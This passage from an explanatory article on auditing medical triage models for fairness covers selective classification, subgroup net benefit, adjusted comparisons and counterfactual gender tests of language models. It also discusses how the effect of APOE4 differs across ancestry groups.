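In a two-stage system, the most serious errors usually occur among patients who never reach the second stage. In the Alzheimer's framework, these patients receive only the Basic Model's prediction, and that model identified far fewer of the patients who progressed than the Advanced Model did. An auditor should therefore report how often the Basic Model is wrong about these patients in each group.

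Hou and colleagues don't break down their 8.0% error rate among non-escalated patients by demographic group, and the data could hardly support a breakdown by race. About 86 of the 451 training patients (19%) were not escalated, and an 8.0% error rate among them means about seven errors. Only 28 of the 451 were not White, so perhaps five of those 28 were not escalated.

These figures matter because the training data never labels a patient as worth escalating when the Basic Model's prediction is below 0.2 or above 0.8, even if that prediction is wrong. If the Basic Model were confidently wrong more often in one group, the Triage Model would learn to leave those patients without the tests.

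Computer scientists study this problem as selective classification, in which a model predicts when it is confident and otherwise abstains, handing the case to a person or a better test. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested it on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose as the models abstained more. In a dataset of sentence pairs, when the model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

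Abstaining removes the least confident predictions first, so it helps a group only if the model's confident predictions about that group tend to be right. Jones and colleagues found that the worst-served groups had unusually many confident errors. In one of the collections, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need diagnosis and treatment.

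These groups combined the true answer with a misleading feature, such as fluid without a tube, and most had nothing to do with demographics. The experiments show what can go wrong but not how often it affects women or ethnic minorities. Later work on fairness had similar results, however. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty, found that abstaining lowered overall error but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

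Uncertainty can also lead to more escalation in a small group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictions tend to be least certain for under-represented groups, so abstention sends more of their cases to humans. In the Alzheimer's framework, such a group would have more scans and lumbar punctures. Better predictions would justify these extra procedures only if the Advanced Model works well for that group. Hou and colleagues trained it on 451 patients, of whom only 12 were Black.

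Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all groups, but the training requires knowing each person's group.
- Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a model that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair, even if the model is confident.
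- *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) lets the user set a separate abstention rate for each group, on the assumption that people will handle the referred cases accurately and fairly.
- The method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers, so that a group's small size alone doesn't trigger abstention.

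### The best case for equal escalation rates

Statistical parity is most attractive when nobody can trust the record of who was in need. Error rates and calibration both treat that record as the truth. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, compared the share of older patients with a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis at a Los Angeles health system with the share that studies of the wider population would lead one to expect:

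| | Recorded | Expected | Recorded as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 43% |
| African American | 5.8% | 18.6% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14% | 31% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 53% |

If these expectations are right, a model could have equal measured error rates and still miss many more African American and Hispanic patients whose disease nobody had recorded. Comparing escalation rates avoids this problem because it doesn't use diagnoses. It also works when a hospital learns the outcome only for the patients it tests. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that statistical parity can still be estimated directly in such settings, but criteria that depend on the outcome cannot.

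But distrusting the records doesn't show that groups have equal need. In Tran and colleagues' figures, the expected rates differ more between groups than the recorded rates do, so equal escalation rates would leave African American patients with too few tests. When Tran and colleagues also counted patients with indirect signs of Alzheimer's disease in their records, such as related diagnoses or medications, though, the share was between 18% and 22% in all four groups. By that estimate, nearly equal escalation rates would be about right. The argument for statistical parity therefore depends on an estimate of need, which isn't used in calculating it.

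Tran and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each group so that the share of patients the model flagged matched the estimated share with the disease. When cases were identified by the indirect signs, the model detected 77% to 81% of them in every group, while conventional models detected 39% to 53%.

Rationing provides another argument for equal escalation rates. If a clinic has 100 scans and far more patients who would benefit about equally, there is no medical reason for one group to receive more than its share. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to jobs and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. Scarce scans resemble these cases as long as need is similar across groups. But Kleinberg and colleagues say that statistical parity is "often neither feasible nor desirable" in risk assessment, and their examples include medical testing.

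Forcing a model toward equal rates can also overshoot. In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) adjusted models that distinguish Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment. They report that this reduced disparities between the sexes, with the ratio of the two prediction rates falling from 1.167 to 0.823. A ratio of 1 means equality, so the adjustment reversed the disparity and made it slightly larger.

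### Net benefit for each group

A model can satisfy any of these equality criteria and still serve everyone badly. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports results for 62,285 cases. The share of readmissions the model missed differed by only about 3 points between racial and ethnic groups, well within the audit's 10-point limit, but it was between 37% and 41% in every group.

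Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, suggest measuring how much good a model does in each group. They start from net benefit, an established measure that subtracts the harm of needless interventions from the benefit of correct ones:

NB = (TP − *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) × FP) ÷ *N*.

TP is the number of patients correctly escalated, FP the number needlessly escalated and *N* the size of the group. The threshold *t* is the risk at which escalation becomes worthwhile. If doctors set the threshold at a 20% risk, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) is 0.25, so four needless escalations offset one correct escalation.

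Ordinary net benefit can mislead when groups have different base rates. With *t* at 20%, the equal-rates model has a net benefit of 125 per 1,000 patients in group A and 200 in group B. It appears to serve group B better, although it misses 180 of that group's patients in need, simply because group B has more patients to catch. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the group's starting position:

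sNB = 1 − *p* + λ × NB,

where *p* is the base rate and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. A subgroup net benefit of 1 describes a group free of the condition, and 0 a group in which everyone has it and nobody receives treatment. If λ is 0.4, the equal-rates model scores 850 per 1,000 in group A and 680 in group B. The equal-errors model scores 856 and 722, so both groups do better with it, even though their escalation rates are 14 points apart.

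Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme, using data on 477,558 people in the UK. Without the programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for the white group and 9,380 for the Asian group, where diabetes is more common. A model that included ethnicity improved the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap from 421 to 373. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk and helped them less.

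For comparison, they calculated the effect of referring a random 5% of people. This policy gives every ethnic group the same chance of referral, and it narrowed the gap between the Asian and white groups. But it did so by making both groups worse off, because most of the people selected didn't need the programme. An auditor who looked only at escalation rates, or only at whether the gap had narrowed, would have approved it.

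When resources are limited, the measure can show how much favouring a disadvantaged group would reduce the benefit to the whole population. In a second example, on lung cancer screening, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assumed that only 3% of people could have a scan and compared different ways of setting the risk threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the most efficient options, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000, while the benefit to the whole population varied by only 0.8. A health service could therefore do noticeably more for the most deprived patients, with little loss of overall benefit, by using a different threshold for them.

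To calculate subgroup net benefit, someone must state how many needless escalations are acceptable for each correct one and how well treatment works. People may dispute these values, but an auditor can repeat the calculation with different ones. Errors in the recorded outcomes also affect the result, and estimates for small groups are imprecise. To apply the measure to the Alzheimer's framework, Hou and colleagues would need to estimate how much a patient gains from an earlier and more certain diagnosis. Their escalation threshold of 0.05 can't serve as *t* because it doesn't refer to a patient's risk.

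## Whether group membership caused the difference

A model may escalate two groups at different rates because the groups differ in need, because it treats similar patients differently, or for both reasons. An auditor can try to separate these explanations with an adjusted comparison, which looks at patients who are alike in the ways that matter medically. An auditor who can run the model can also test it more directly by changing only the gender or race in a patient's record and seeing whether the decision changes.

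### Comparing patients of equal severity

The simplest adjusted comparison is stratification. The auditor sorts patients by severity and compares the groups within each level. Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients, C and D, and two models:

| | Patients | Severity-only model escalates | Uneven model escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C, severe | 600 | 360 (60%) | 300 (50%) |
| Group C, mild | 400 | 40 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
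| Group C, all | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 340 (34%) |
| Group D, severe | 200 | 120 (60%) | 140 (70%) |
| Group D, mild | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 (25%) |
| Group D, all | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 340 (34%) |

The severity-only model escalates 40% of group C and 20% of group D. But it escalates both groups at the same rate within each severity level, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from group C having three times as many severe cases.

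The uneven model escalates 34% of each group, so a contingency test on those totals would give *p* = 1. But the model escalates group D more often at both severity levels, by 20 percentage points among severe cases and 15 among mild ones. The totals match only because group C is sicker. An auditor can combine the two gaps into one figure by weighting each by its level's share of all patients. Of the 2,000 patients, 40% are severe cases and 60% are mild, so the adjusted gap is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 15 = 17 points.

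Stratifying by several clinical factors at once, like combining demographic characteristics, soon leaves too few patients in each cell. Most auditors therefore use regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others fixed. For a yes-or-no decision, the usual form is logistic regression:

log odds of escalation = *a* + *b* × group + *c* × severity.

The odds are the chance of escalation divided by the chance of no escalation, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 70% chance means odds of 2.33. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the adjusted odds ratio, which is 1 if equally severe patients have the same odds in both groups. For the uneven model, the odds ratio for group C against group D is 0.43 among severe cases and 0.33 among mild ones. This formula uses a single ratio for both severity levels, so it would give a value between 0.33 and 0.43.

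### Race and urgency at a Boston hospital

In *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay*, Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made an adjusted comparison of human triage decisions. They analysed 389,835 adult visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Nurses there use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Coggan and colleagues counted levels 1 and 2 as urgent, about 37% of the visits.

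The researchers adjusted for information available at triage: the patient's main complaint, pain score, temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure, how and when the patient arrived, the range of years in which the visit took place, and any hospital visit in the previous 30 days. To compare Black and White patients, they estimated from these factors how likely each patient was to be Black. They then paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit that had nearly the same estimate. This technique, called propensity-score matching, produces two sets of visits with a similar mix of complaints, vital signs and the other factors.

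The adjusted odds of an urgent rating for Black patients were 0.76 times those for White patients (95% interval 0.75 to 0.78). If nurses rated 40% of White patients urgent, they would rate about 34% of comparable Black patients urgent at this ratio. The odds ratio was 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for Asian patients, both compared with White patients, and 1.16 for men compared with women.

The interval is narrow because there were many visits, and it covers only chance variation. It may be slightly too narrow, because the 190,578 patients averaged about two visits each. A larger uncertainty is whether the matched patients were alike. Coggan and colleagues had no data on income, on most of a patient's medical history, or on whether a relative was there to describe the symptoms. They acknowledge that such factors could explain part of the difference. The results also come from one hospital.

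### Which factors to adjust for

The triage analysis also lacked insurance status, but this is a different problem from lacking medical history. A history of heart disease makes chest pain more dangerous. If one group has more heart disease and the auditor leaves it out of the analysis, a justified difference in urgency will look like bias. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose nurses gave lower priority to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, even though insurance doesn't make chest pain more dangerous. If Black patients were more likely to be on Medicaid, adjusting for insurance would remove some of the unequal treatment from the estimate. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, call this included-variable bias.

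Their main example is the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company promoted only employees with a high-school diploma, which fewer Black employees had and which had little to do with job performance. A later version of the work, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns the case into a simple model in which promotion depends on experience and a diploma. Suppose 30% of Black employees and 70% of White employees have diplomas, experience is the same in both groups, and the company promotes half of those with a diploma. It then promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of White employees. Adjusting for experience alone leaves the 20-point gap unchanged, but also adjusting for the diploma removes it.

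Adjusting for earlier specialist referrals can hide a difference between groups in a triage audit. If doctors refer one group less often for the same symptoms, and the model prioritizes patients with a referral, the adjustment will make the model look fair.

Coggan and colleagues' second analysis, of who was admitted to hospital, found an odds ratio of 0.74 for Black patients after adjusting for the urgency level the nurse had assigned, among other factors. Urgency is an obvious factor to include because sicker patients need admission more. But the first analysis suggests that nurses may have rated Black patients as less urgent than equally ill White patients. If so, the adjustment compares Black patients with White patients who were less ill, and 0.74 understates the difference in admission.

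Jung and colleagues' solution is to count a factor only to the extent that it predicts what the decision is about. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps, which in a triage audit would be:

1. Use everything in the record to estimate each patient's need for escalation.
2. Compare the groups' odds of escalation, adjusting for that estimate and nothing else.
3. Calculate how far the answer could change if the estimates of need are wrong.

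A referral that only weakly predicts need then has little effect on the estimate, so it can't explain away a gap. A history of heart disease has a larger effect because it predicts need.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 when New York police stopped a pedestrian. Officers could then frisk the person, meaning pat down their clothing, if they suspected a weapon. They frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The size of the disparity depended heavily on the adjustment:

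| Adjusted for | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to White pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

Adjusting for nearly every recorded factor shrank the disparity because some factors, such as "furtive movements", were recorded more often for some groups but barely predicted a weapon. The disparity grew when the adjustment was for risk alone, because 2.7% of the White pedestrians whom police stopped were armed, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. A disparity remained even when Jung and colleagues assumed that officers had acted on some unrecorded clue that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

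The method works best when the purpose of a decision is clear and its outcome is on record, as when police frisk people for weapons. In triage, need is harder to define, and an estimate trained on biased records will carry the bias into the adjustment. Factors other than risk may also be legitimate grounds for a decision. Jung and colleagues let the auditor add these separately. When they added location, the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6, while the ratio for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2. They warn that adding any such factor can bring back included-variable bias.

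A single adjusted ratio can also hide a disparity that changes direction with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but frisked Black pedestrians more often when risk was high. A triage model could similarly send too many of a group's mild cases for tests and too few of its severe ones, and the two errors could cancel out in the average.

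A simpler check on each factor is whether it was known when the decision was made. Coggan and colleagues left the final diagnosis out of their analysis of urgency because the nurse couldn't have known it. An auditor can then ask whether each remaining factor predicts need and whether earlier unequal care could have produced it. Both may be true of some factors, such as the number of past specialist visits, so the safest course is to report the comparison with and without them. The prior-authorization audit's adjustment for medical guideline raises fewer doubts because the guideline sets the rules for the decision.

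### Changing the recorded group

An auditor who has the model can check, without a regression, whether it uses gender or race. With Hou and colleagues' Triage Model, for example, the auditor could switch every patient's recorded gender, rerun the model and count how many decisions change.

This test needs no scans or follow-up, so the auditor could include all 1,142 participants instead of the 100 in the test set. The lack of Black patients made the group comparison by race almost useless, but it would matter much less here because the auditor can change the recorded race of the other patients. The result would be exact for the patients tested, since the model's decision for each one either changes or stays the same.

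Language models are harder to test this way. Their input describes the patient in ordinary text, so a first name or pronoun may reveal gender even without a field for it. Their output can also vary for the same text, so an auditor needs many cases and a measure of how often the output changes by chance.

### Five language models and 9,346 pairs of cases

In *EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026), Young and Matthews used emergency records from the same Boston hospital as Coggan and colleagues. They turned the records into short descriptions with the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications. For 9,346 cases, they also wrote a version with the opposite gender and asked five language models to assign each version an Emergency Severity Index level.

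The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of the patient's gender and race. In the second version they changed the name and the gender together, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male". They kept race the same, so the audit can't show whether the models use race.

They report how often the two versions received different levels, which they call the flip rate. They also divide the number of pairs in which the woman received the less urgent level by the number in which the man did. If gender has no effect, this ratio should be close to 1. The 95% intervals come from resampling the pairs 10,000 times:

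| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate without name, age and gender | Woman less urgent ÷ man less urgent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) |

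Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to chance, and they conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender. The flip rates don't support this for every model. With the name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a case are identical, so any flips must be chance variation between runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 11.9% of these identical pairs, almost exactly as often as when the gender differed. Mistral-Small-3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super changed their answers even more often on identical text. Young and Matthews measured chance variation directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, where 2 of 499 repeated cases received a different level.

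The ratio is better evidence, because chance should produce flips in both directions equally often. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent in about 8% of pairs and the man less urgent in about 4%. Among chest-pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini-3-Flash had a smaller imbalance overall, but its ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. For Mistral-Small-3.2 and GPT-4.1-Nano, the intervals for the ratio include 1.

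A comparison of men and women as groups would have missed this. The share of patients rated 1 or 2 differed between the genders by at most 2.4 points for any of the five models, so all five would have passed an audit of these rates with a 5-point margin. Some flips cancel out, and others, such as a change from level 3 to level 4, don't affect the share rated urgent. The paired design is also more sensitive because it compares each patient with an otherwise identical one, which removes the variation between patients.

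Young and Matthews changed the name and the gender separately for two models to find out whether either mattered. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the stated gender and the pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, while replacing a name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02. This suggests that the stated gender had a direct influence, though the ratio was higher (2.15) when both the name and the gender changed.

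The results for Gemini-3-Flash are harder to interpret. Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of answers and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, while changing both flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender make the model's answers more stable. But they ran the gender-only and name-only tests through a different online service from the main test, which may account for many of the extra flips.

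Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed results. The ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 for Gemini-3-Flash and barely changed for DeepSeek-V3.1 (2.12). For GPT-4.1-Nano it fell from 1.11 to 0.80, so the model now rated the man less urgent more often than the woman. A hospital that adds such an instruction should repeat the test afterwards.

### One case of headache, 630 answers

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, published in June, tested a single case many times. The patient describes two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea in the morning and seeing spots, which can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull. Wong varied only the last sentence, which gave the patient's age and, in most versions, gender. Three language models answered each of seven versions 30 times, for 630 answers in total. The table shows how often they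 sent the patient to the emergency room instead of recommending a doctor's appointment or self-care:

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

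At age 25, Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.011 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and below 0.001 for the other two. At age 65, the models treated men and women the same. The 20-point gap for GPT-5.4-mini at age 38 isn't significant (*p* = 0.08), but with 30 answers per version the test could easily miss a gap of that size.

These p-values come from repeated answers to one case. They show that gender affected the models' decisions about this headache, and more runs would make that conclusion firmer. Finding out how common the effect is across patients would require more cases.

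Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no known cause, is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini 3.5 Flash named it for all 30 women aged 38 but only 8 of the 30 men. Doctors usually manage the condition outside hospital, so a model that gives this diagnosis may recommend an appointment, while one that identifies a possible tumour recommends the emergency room.

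This is plausible, but the diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the condition in every answer about 25-year-old men and women, yet it sent 97% of the men and 7% of the women to the emergency room. For the men, it usually also listed a tumour or other mass. But Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them to the emergency room. An experiment that gave the models the diagnosis and then varied the gender would test the explanation more directly.

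Wong also argues that the lower urgency for women is a mistake, because intracranial hypertension can permanently damage sight and these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. But no clinicians reviewed the answers, so the study can't show which emergency-room rate is closest to good practice. The three-way choice is also crude, because many of the appointments recommended for women were urgent.

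Results like these apply only to the model versions tested. Wong tested later Gemini and GPT models than Young and Matthews did, but on a different case, so the two audits can't show whether either family improved. Wong left out the makers' most capable models and chose cheaper ones because developers are more likely to build them into symptom checkers. Neither audit covers the newer models released since. A hospital would need to repeat the test on the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions to the model.

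### Bias that a change of label leaves in place

Changing the gender or race in a patient's record detects only whether the model uses that entry directly. A model can also use a proxy, which is other information in the record that differs between groups, and the proxy stays the same when the recorded gender or race changes. Jung and colleagues simulated police decisions about frisking pedestrians that never used race. Changing a person's race would have altered none of these decisions, yet the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for equally risky White pedestrians. The simulated officers relied on factors that differed by race but had little to do with weapons.

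Medical text has many possible proxies for demographic details. Young and Matthews cite work by Zhang, who found that medications and the wording of a complaint can trigger bias in emergency triage even after the explicit details are removed. Young and Matthews' own test without name, age and gender can't detect this because both versions of a case become identical, so the ratio should be close to 1 however biased the model is. To look for proxies, an auditor has to compare real men and women with similar needs.

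Real patients also differ in ways that an edited record doesn't capture. When an auditor changes a man's record to "female", the complaint is still what the nurse wrote for a man. Women may describe the same illness differently, and nurses may take their account of pain less seriously. If either makes a sick woman's record look less alarming, a model could underestimate how urgent her case is, even if it gives the same answer for both records in every edited pair.

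The same is true of bias in the training data. If nurses underrated Black patients in the past, as the Boston figures suggest they may have, a model trained to copy their decisions could learn to give less weight to complaints that are more common among Black patients, even if it never receives the patient's race.

A decision that changes with the recorded group isn't always biased. Some diseases are more likely in one gender than another, and a doctor who ignored this would make worse diagnoses. Wong accepts that intracranial hypertension is a reasonable diagnosis to consider in a young woman with these symptoms, and objects only to treating her case as less urgent because of it. The test can show that a model uses gender, but whether it should depends on what gender adds to the other information about a patient's need.

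## Genetic risk, education and sex: inputs that mean different things in different groups

Hou and colleagues infer that clinical factors drive their Alzheimer's model and demographic bias does not, because the result for APOE4 was significant and those for gender, race and education were not. This inference assumes that clinical and demographic factors are separate, but the frequency of APOE4 and its effect on Alzheimer's risk both vary between populations, and memory test scores depend partly on schooling and sex.

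### The argument from APOE4

Even if the published *p* = 0.02 is correct, a significant result for APOE4 and non-significant results for the demographic characteristics don't show that APOE4 matters more. In the reconstructed counts, the gap in escalation rates between APOE4 carriers and other patients was about 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 35. The interval for the 3-point gender gap is nearly as wide, so the two gaps could be the same size.

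The model can also give race, gender and education considerable weight. It is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which scores a new patient by comparing the record with those of past patients. The similarity of two records is

exp(−γ*d*²),

where *d* is the distance between them and γ is a constant. A patient whose record is close to those of many past patients worth escalating gets a high score. Hou and colleagues standardized the numerical inputs, so a difference of one standard deviation in a test score amounts to a distance of 1. Each racial category has its own yes-or-no column. Changing a patient's race from White to Black alters two of these columns and moves the record by √2, as far as a change of 1.4 standard deviations in a test score would. Whether that raises or lowers the escalation score depends largely on the training set's 12 Black patients.

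Nor does a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease necessarily show who would gain from more testing. Suppose that carrying APOE4 triples the odds of progression. The table shows four patients, the certainty of the Basic Model's prediction for each (its distance from 0.5), and the most that certainty could rise after the advanced tests:

| Cognitive test results | APOE4 | Predicted risk | Certainty | Largest possible gain |
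|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | 10% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Good | Yes | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Poor | No | 60% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Poor | Yes | 82% | 0.32 | 0.18 |

In the training data, escalation counts as worthwhile only if certainty rises by more than 0.2. Only the carrier can meet that condition in the pair with good results, and only the non-carrier can in the pair with poor results. APOE4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's in both pairs, but it makes testing more useful when results are good and less useful when they are poor.

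This may explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Hou and colleagues explain individual decisions with SHAP, a method that assigns each input a share of the gap between a patient's score and the average score. They list the absence of APOE4 among the most influential inputs for both of their example patients. In their account, it counted towards testing the patient who scored 0.50 and against testing the one who scored 0.04. Yet their fairness table shows a higher escalation rate for carriers.

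All of this can happen when a model's inputs interact. If 80% of patients had good test results, and the model escalated everyone who could gain more than 0.2, it would escalate 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. It would still escalate some patients because they lacked APOE4. Strictly, a positive SHAP value means only that an input's value raised that patient's score, and the same value may lower another patient's score. Hou and colleagues write instead that a positive SHAP value means larger values of the input make escalation more likely.

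A SHAP explanation that includes a recognized risk factor therefore shows that the model uses that factor, but not whether the model uses it well, or equally well in every group.

### APOE4 in different populations

Everyone has two copies of the APOE gene, and the most common version is APOE3. Researchers usually measure the effect of APOE4 by comparing people who have one or two copies of it with people who have two copies of APOE3. Farrer, Cupples and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Age, Sex, and Ethnicity on the Association Between Apolipoprotein E*, pooled data from 40 research teams on 5,930 people with Alzheimer's disease and 8,607 without dementia. Belloy, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *APOE Genotype and Alzheimer Disease Risk Across Age, Sex, and Population Ancestry*, repeated the comparison with 68,756 people. The odds ratios below are for one copy of APOE4 and one of APOE3:

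| | APOE4 as a share of all APOE copies in people without dementia (1997) | Odds ratio, 1997 (95% interval) | Odds ratio, 2023 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian (Japanese only in 1997) | 9% | 5.6 (3.9 to 8.0) | 4.5 (4.0 to 5.2) |
| White | 14% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.8) | 3.5 (3.3 to 3.7) |
| Black | 19% | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.8) | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.5) |
| Hispanic | 11% | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.4) | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.2) |

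The 1997 odds ratio for Black participants came from only 475 people, in studies with inconsistent results. Belloy and colleagues found a clear effect of APOE4 in 7,145 Black participants, though it was smaller than in White participants. For two copies of APOE4, their odds ratios were 13.0 for White, 6.5 for Black and 3.6 for Hispanic participants.

Ghisays, Khajouei and colleagues (2025) used the health records of 85,109 Americans aged 60 and over in *Impact of APOE4-related dementia risk in underrepresented groups*. They found APOE4 in 38% of Black, 25% of White and 22% of Hispanic participants. Carriers received a dementia diagnosis at 1.25 times the rate of non-carriers among Black participants, 1.54 times among Hispanic participants and 1.55 times among White participants. The effect of two copies appears to differ more, with a hazard ratio of 3.7 for White participants (95% interval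 2.9 to 4.7) and 1.5 for Black participants (0.9 to 2.5), though Ghisays and colleagues describe the effect of APOE4 as similar across the groups. They counted every kind of dementia, which probably makes the effect of APOE4 look smaller than it is for Alzheimer's alone.

Biology may account for part of the difference. According to the review *Apolipoprotein E in Alzheimer's disease*, people whose APOE4 gene lies in a stretch of DNA of African origin tend to produce less of the harmful protein. An autopsy study, *Sex Differences in Amyloid Pathology by Race, Ancestry, and Apolipoprotein E ε4*, found that APOE4 had a smaller effect on Alzheimer's plaques in people with more African ancestry.

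How researchers recruit participants may also explain some of the difference. When Belloy and colleagues analysed the age at which the disease began, instead of comparing patients with controls, two copies of APOE4 had almost the same effect in Black participants (hazard ratio 2.23) as in White participants (2.32).

The effect of APOE4 varies less by sex. Farrer and colleagues found that the extra risk for women was 1.5 times as large among people with one copy of APOE4 as among people with none. Belloy and colleagues found that one copy had a larger effect in women than in men only between the ages of 60 and 70. A pooled analysis of 30,539 people, *Impact of sex, ancestry, and local ancestry on Apolipoprotein E (APOE)*, found no significant difference in its effect between men and women.

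These differences matter for Hou and colleagues' framework because its Basic Model is a logistic regression that gives APOE4 the same weight for every patient. About 94% of the patients with advanced measurements were White, so the weight mostly reflects the effect in White people. If a patient had a 20% risk of progression without APOE4, the 2023 odds ratios imply that one copy would raise the risk to 46% for a White patient, 35% for a Black patient, 32% for a Hispanic patient and 53% for an East Asian patient. A model that applied the White odds ratio to everyone would predict 46% for all four. The real errors could be smaller or larger, because these odds ratios describe who has Alzheimer's disease, while the model predicts who will progress from mild cognitive impairment within two years.

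An audit of escalation rates probably would not reveal this problem. A prediction of 46% is close to 50%, so the model would probably escalate all four patients. The higher frequency of APOE4 among Black patients would barely change their escalation rate either. If the model escalates 86% of carriers and 69% of other patients, and 38% of Black and 25% of White patients are carriers, it would escalate about 75% of Black patients and 73% of White patients. To find the error, an auditor has to check whether carriers in each group progress as often as the model predicts.

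Twelve Black patients are far too few to correct the model by estimating a separate APOE4 weight for each racial group. Belloy and colleagues also warn against using race as a stand-in for genetic variation. More than half of their Hispanic participants were Caribbean, and the review of APOE reports strong effects in South American groups but negligible ones in Mexican groups. A single weight for all Hispanic patients would therefore be wrong for many of them.

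More varied data would help but are scarce. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* found that in 9 of 24 datasets, more than 80% of participants were White. *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions* reports that the study that supplied Hou and colleagues' data now aims to recruit 50% to 60% of new participants from under-represented groups.

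### Schooling and test scores

Cognitive test scores reflect education as well as disease. The MMSE includes arithmetic, writing and copying a drawing, all of which are easier for people who spent longer at school. In 1993, Crum and colleagues published MMSE norms from a survey of 18,056 American adults. The median score was 29 out of 30 for people with at least nine years of schooling, 26 for those with five to eight years, and 22 for those with four years or fewer.

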